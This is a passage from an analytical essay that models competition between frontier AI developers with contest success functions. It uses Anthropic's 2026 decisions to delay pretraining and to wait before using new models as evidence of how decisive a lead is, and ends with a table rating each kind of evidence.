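Developers' decisions are evidence of how decisive they think a lead is. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, without waiting for other companies. He left limits on the pace of progress to coordination between companies and governments, which he said would avoid sacrificing commercial advantage.

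Anthropic went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced steps the company had taken alone and proposed laws for the whole industry. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to make every company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days.

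The table estimates how much each step would set back a lab that took it alone while level with one rival. The delays are Lifland's estimates, except in the second row. We calculated the chances with the difference form. For the two waiting periods, the table uses his delay to the later milestone.

| Step taken alone | Delay | Chance of winning, m = 0.075 a month | Chance of winning, m = 1 a month |
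|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 49.8% | 47.9% |
| The same, if all six weeks are lost | 6 weeks | 47.4% | 20.1% |
| 14-day wait throughout | 4 weeks | 48.3% | 28.5% |
| 60–90-day wait throughout | 3.5–5 months | 40.7–43.5% | 0.7–2.9% |

In Lifland's model, the pretraining delay sets a company back by only a few days because other research continues. Anthropic has adopted the less burdensome steps on its own and asked governments to impose the most burdensome one on everybody. A company would behave this way if it thought a lead was valuable but not all-important. But this behavior is also consistent with a wide range of values of m, particularly if Lifland is right that the pretraining delay sets a company back so little.

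An all-pay race fits only under further conditions. If Anthropic were level with a rival in such a race, a delay of two or three days would lose it the prize. If it were two months ahead, it could delay six weeks without losing the prize. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial compared with the usual gaps between companies, which suggests he thinks a delay that long would hurt Anthropic's position.

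His decision could also have causes unrelated to the CSF. A developer that thinks the danger is greater, or minds less if a rival succeeds safely, will slow down more at any value of m. Amodei also says many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, so its spending on safety may help it hire better staff. Raising s would then lower performance by less than the standard race model assumes.

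Observers disagree about how much Anthropic has given up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was only a normal gap between training runs. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while also competing on safety. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead, but as its chief executive he has reasons to present its choices favorably.

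### The form each kind of evidence favors

| Evidence | What it favors | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Ratio form on compute, or difference form on its logarithm, rather than difference form on raw compute | Strong |
| Changes of first place and Google's recovery | Smooth forms over an all-pay race decided by an early lead | Weak, because close rivals also trade places when luck is small |
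| Arena ratings | No form for the race | None |
| Carbon's effect on nine tests | Forms that satisfy the third-party axiom | Very weak |
| Prices and specialized models | Smooth forms that give shares of the market | Moderate, for today's market |
| AI-driven research | Decisiveness per month that rises over time | Moderate in theory, weak in the rankings |
| Possible decisive military power | All-pay form between states | Disputed, with no direct evidence |
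| Anthropic's decisions on slowing down | Less decisiveness than in an all-pay race between level rivals | Weak |

The ratio form applied to compute is the best starting point for modelling commercial competition in late 2026, with its output interpreted as market share. None of this evidence gives a reliable value for r. A modeller who expects AI to automate AI research should also include some chance of a single winner, because that possibility can dominate developers' incentives long before anyone knows whether a single winner is possible.

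Applying the same formula to competition between the United States and China requires further argument. The lead between them is longer, the prize includes military power, and the case for modeling their competition as an all-pay race depends on a sudden advantage that no state has yet had.
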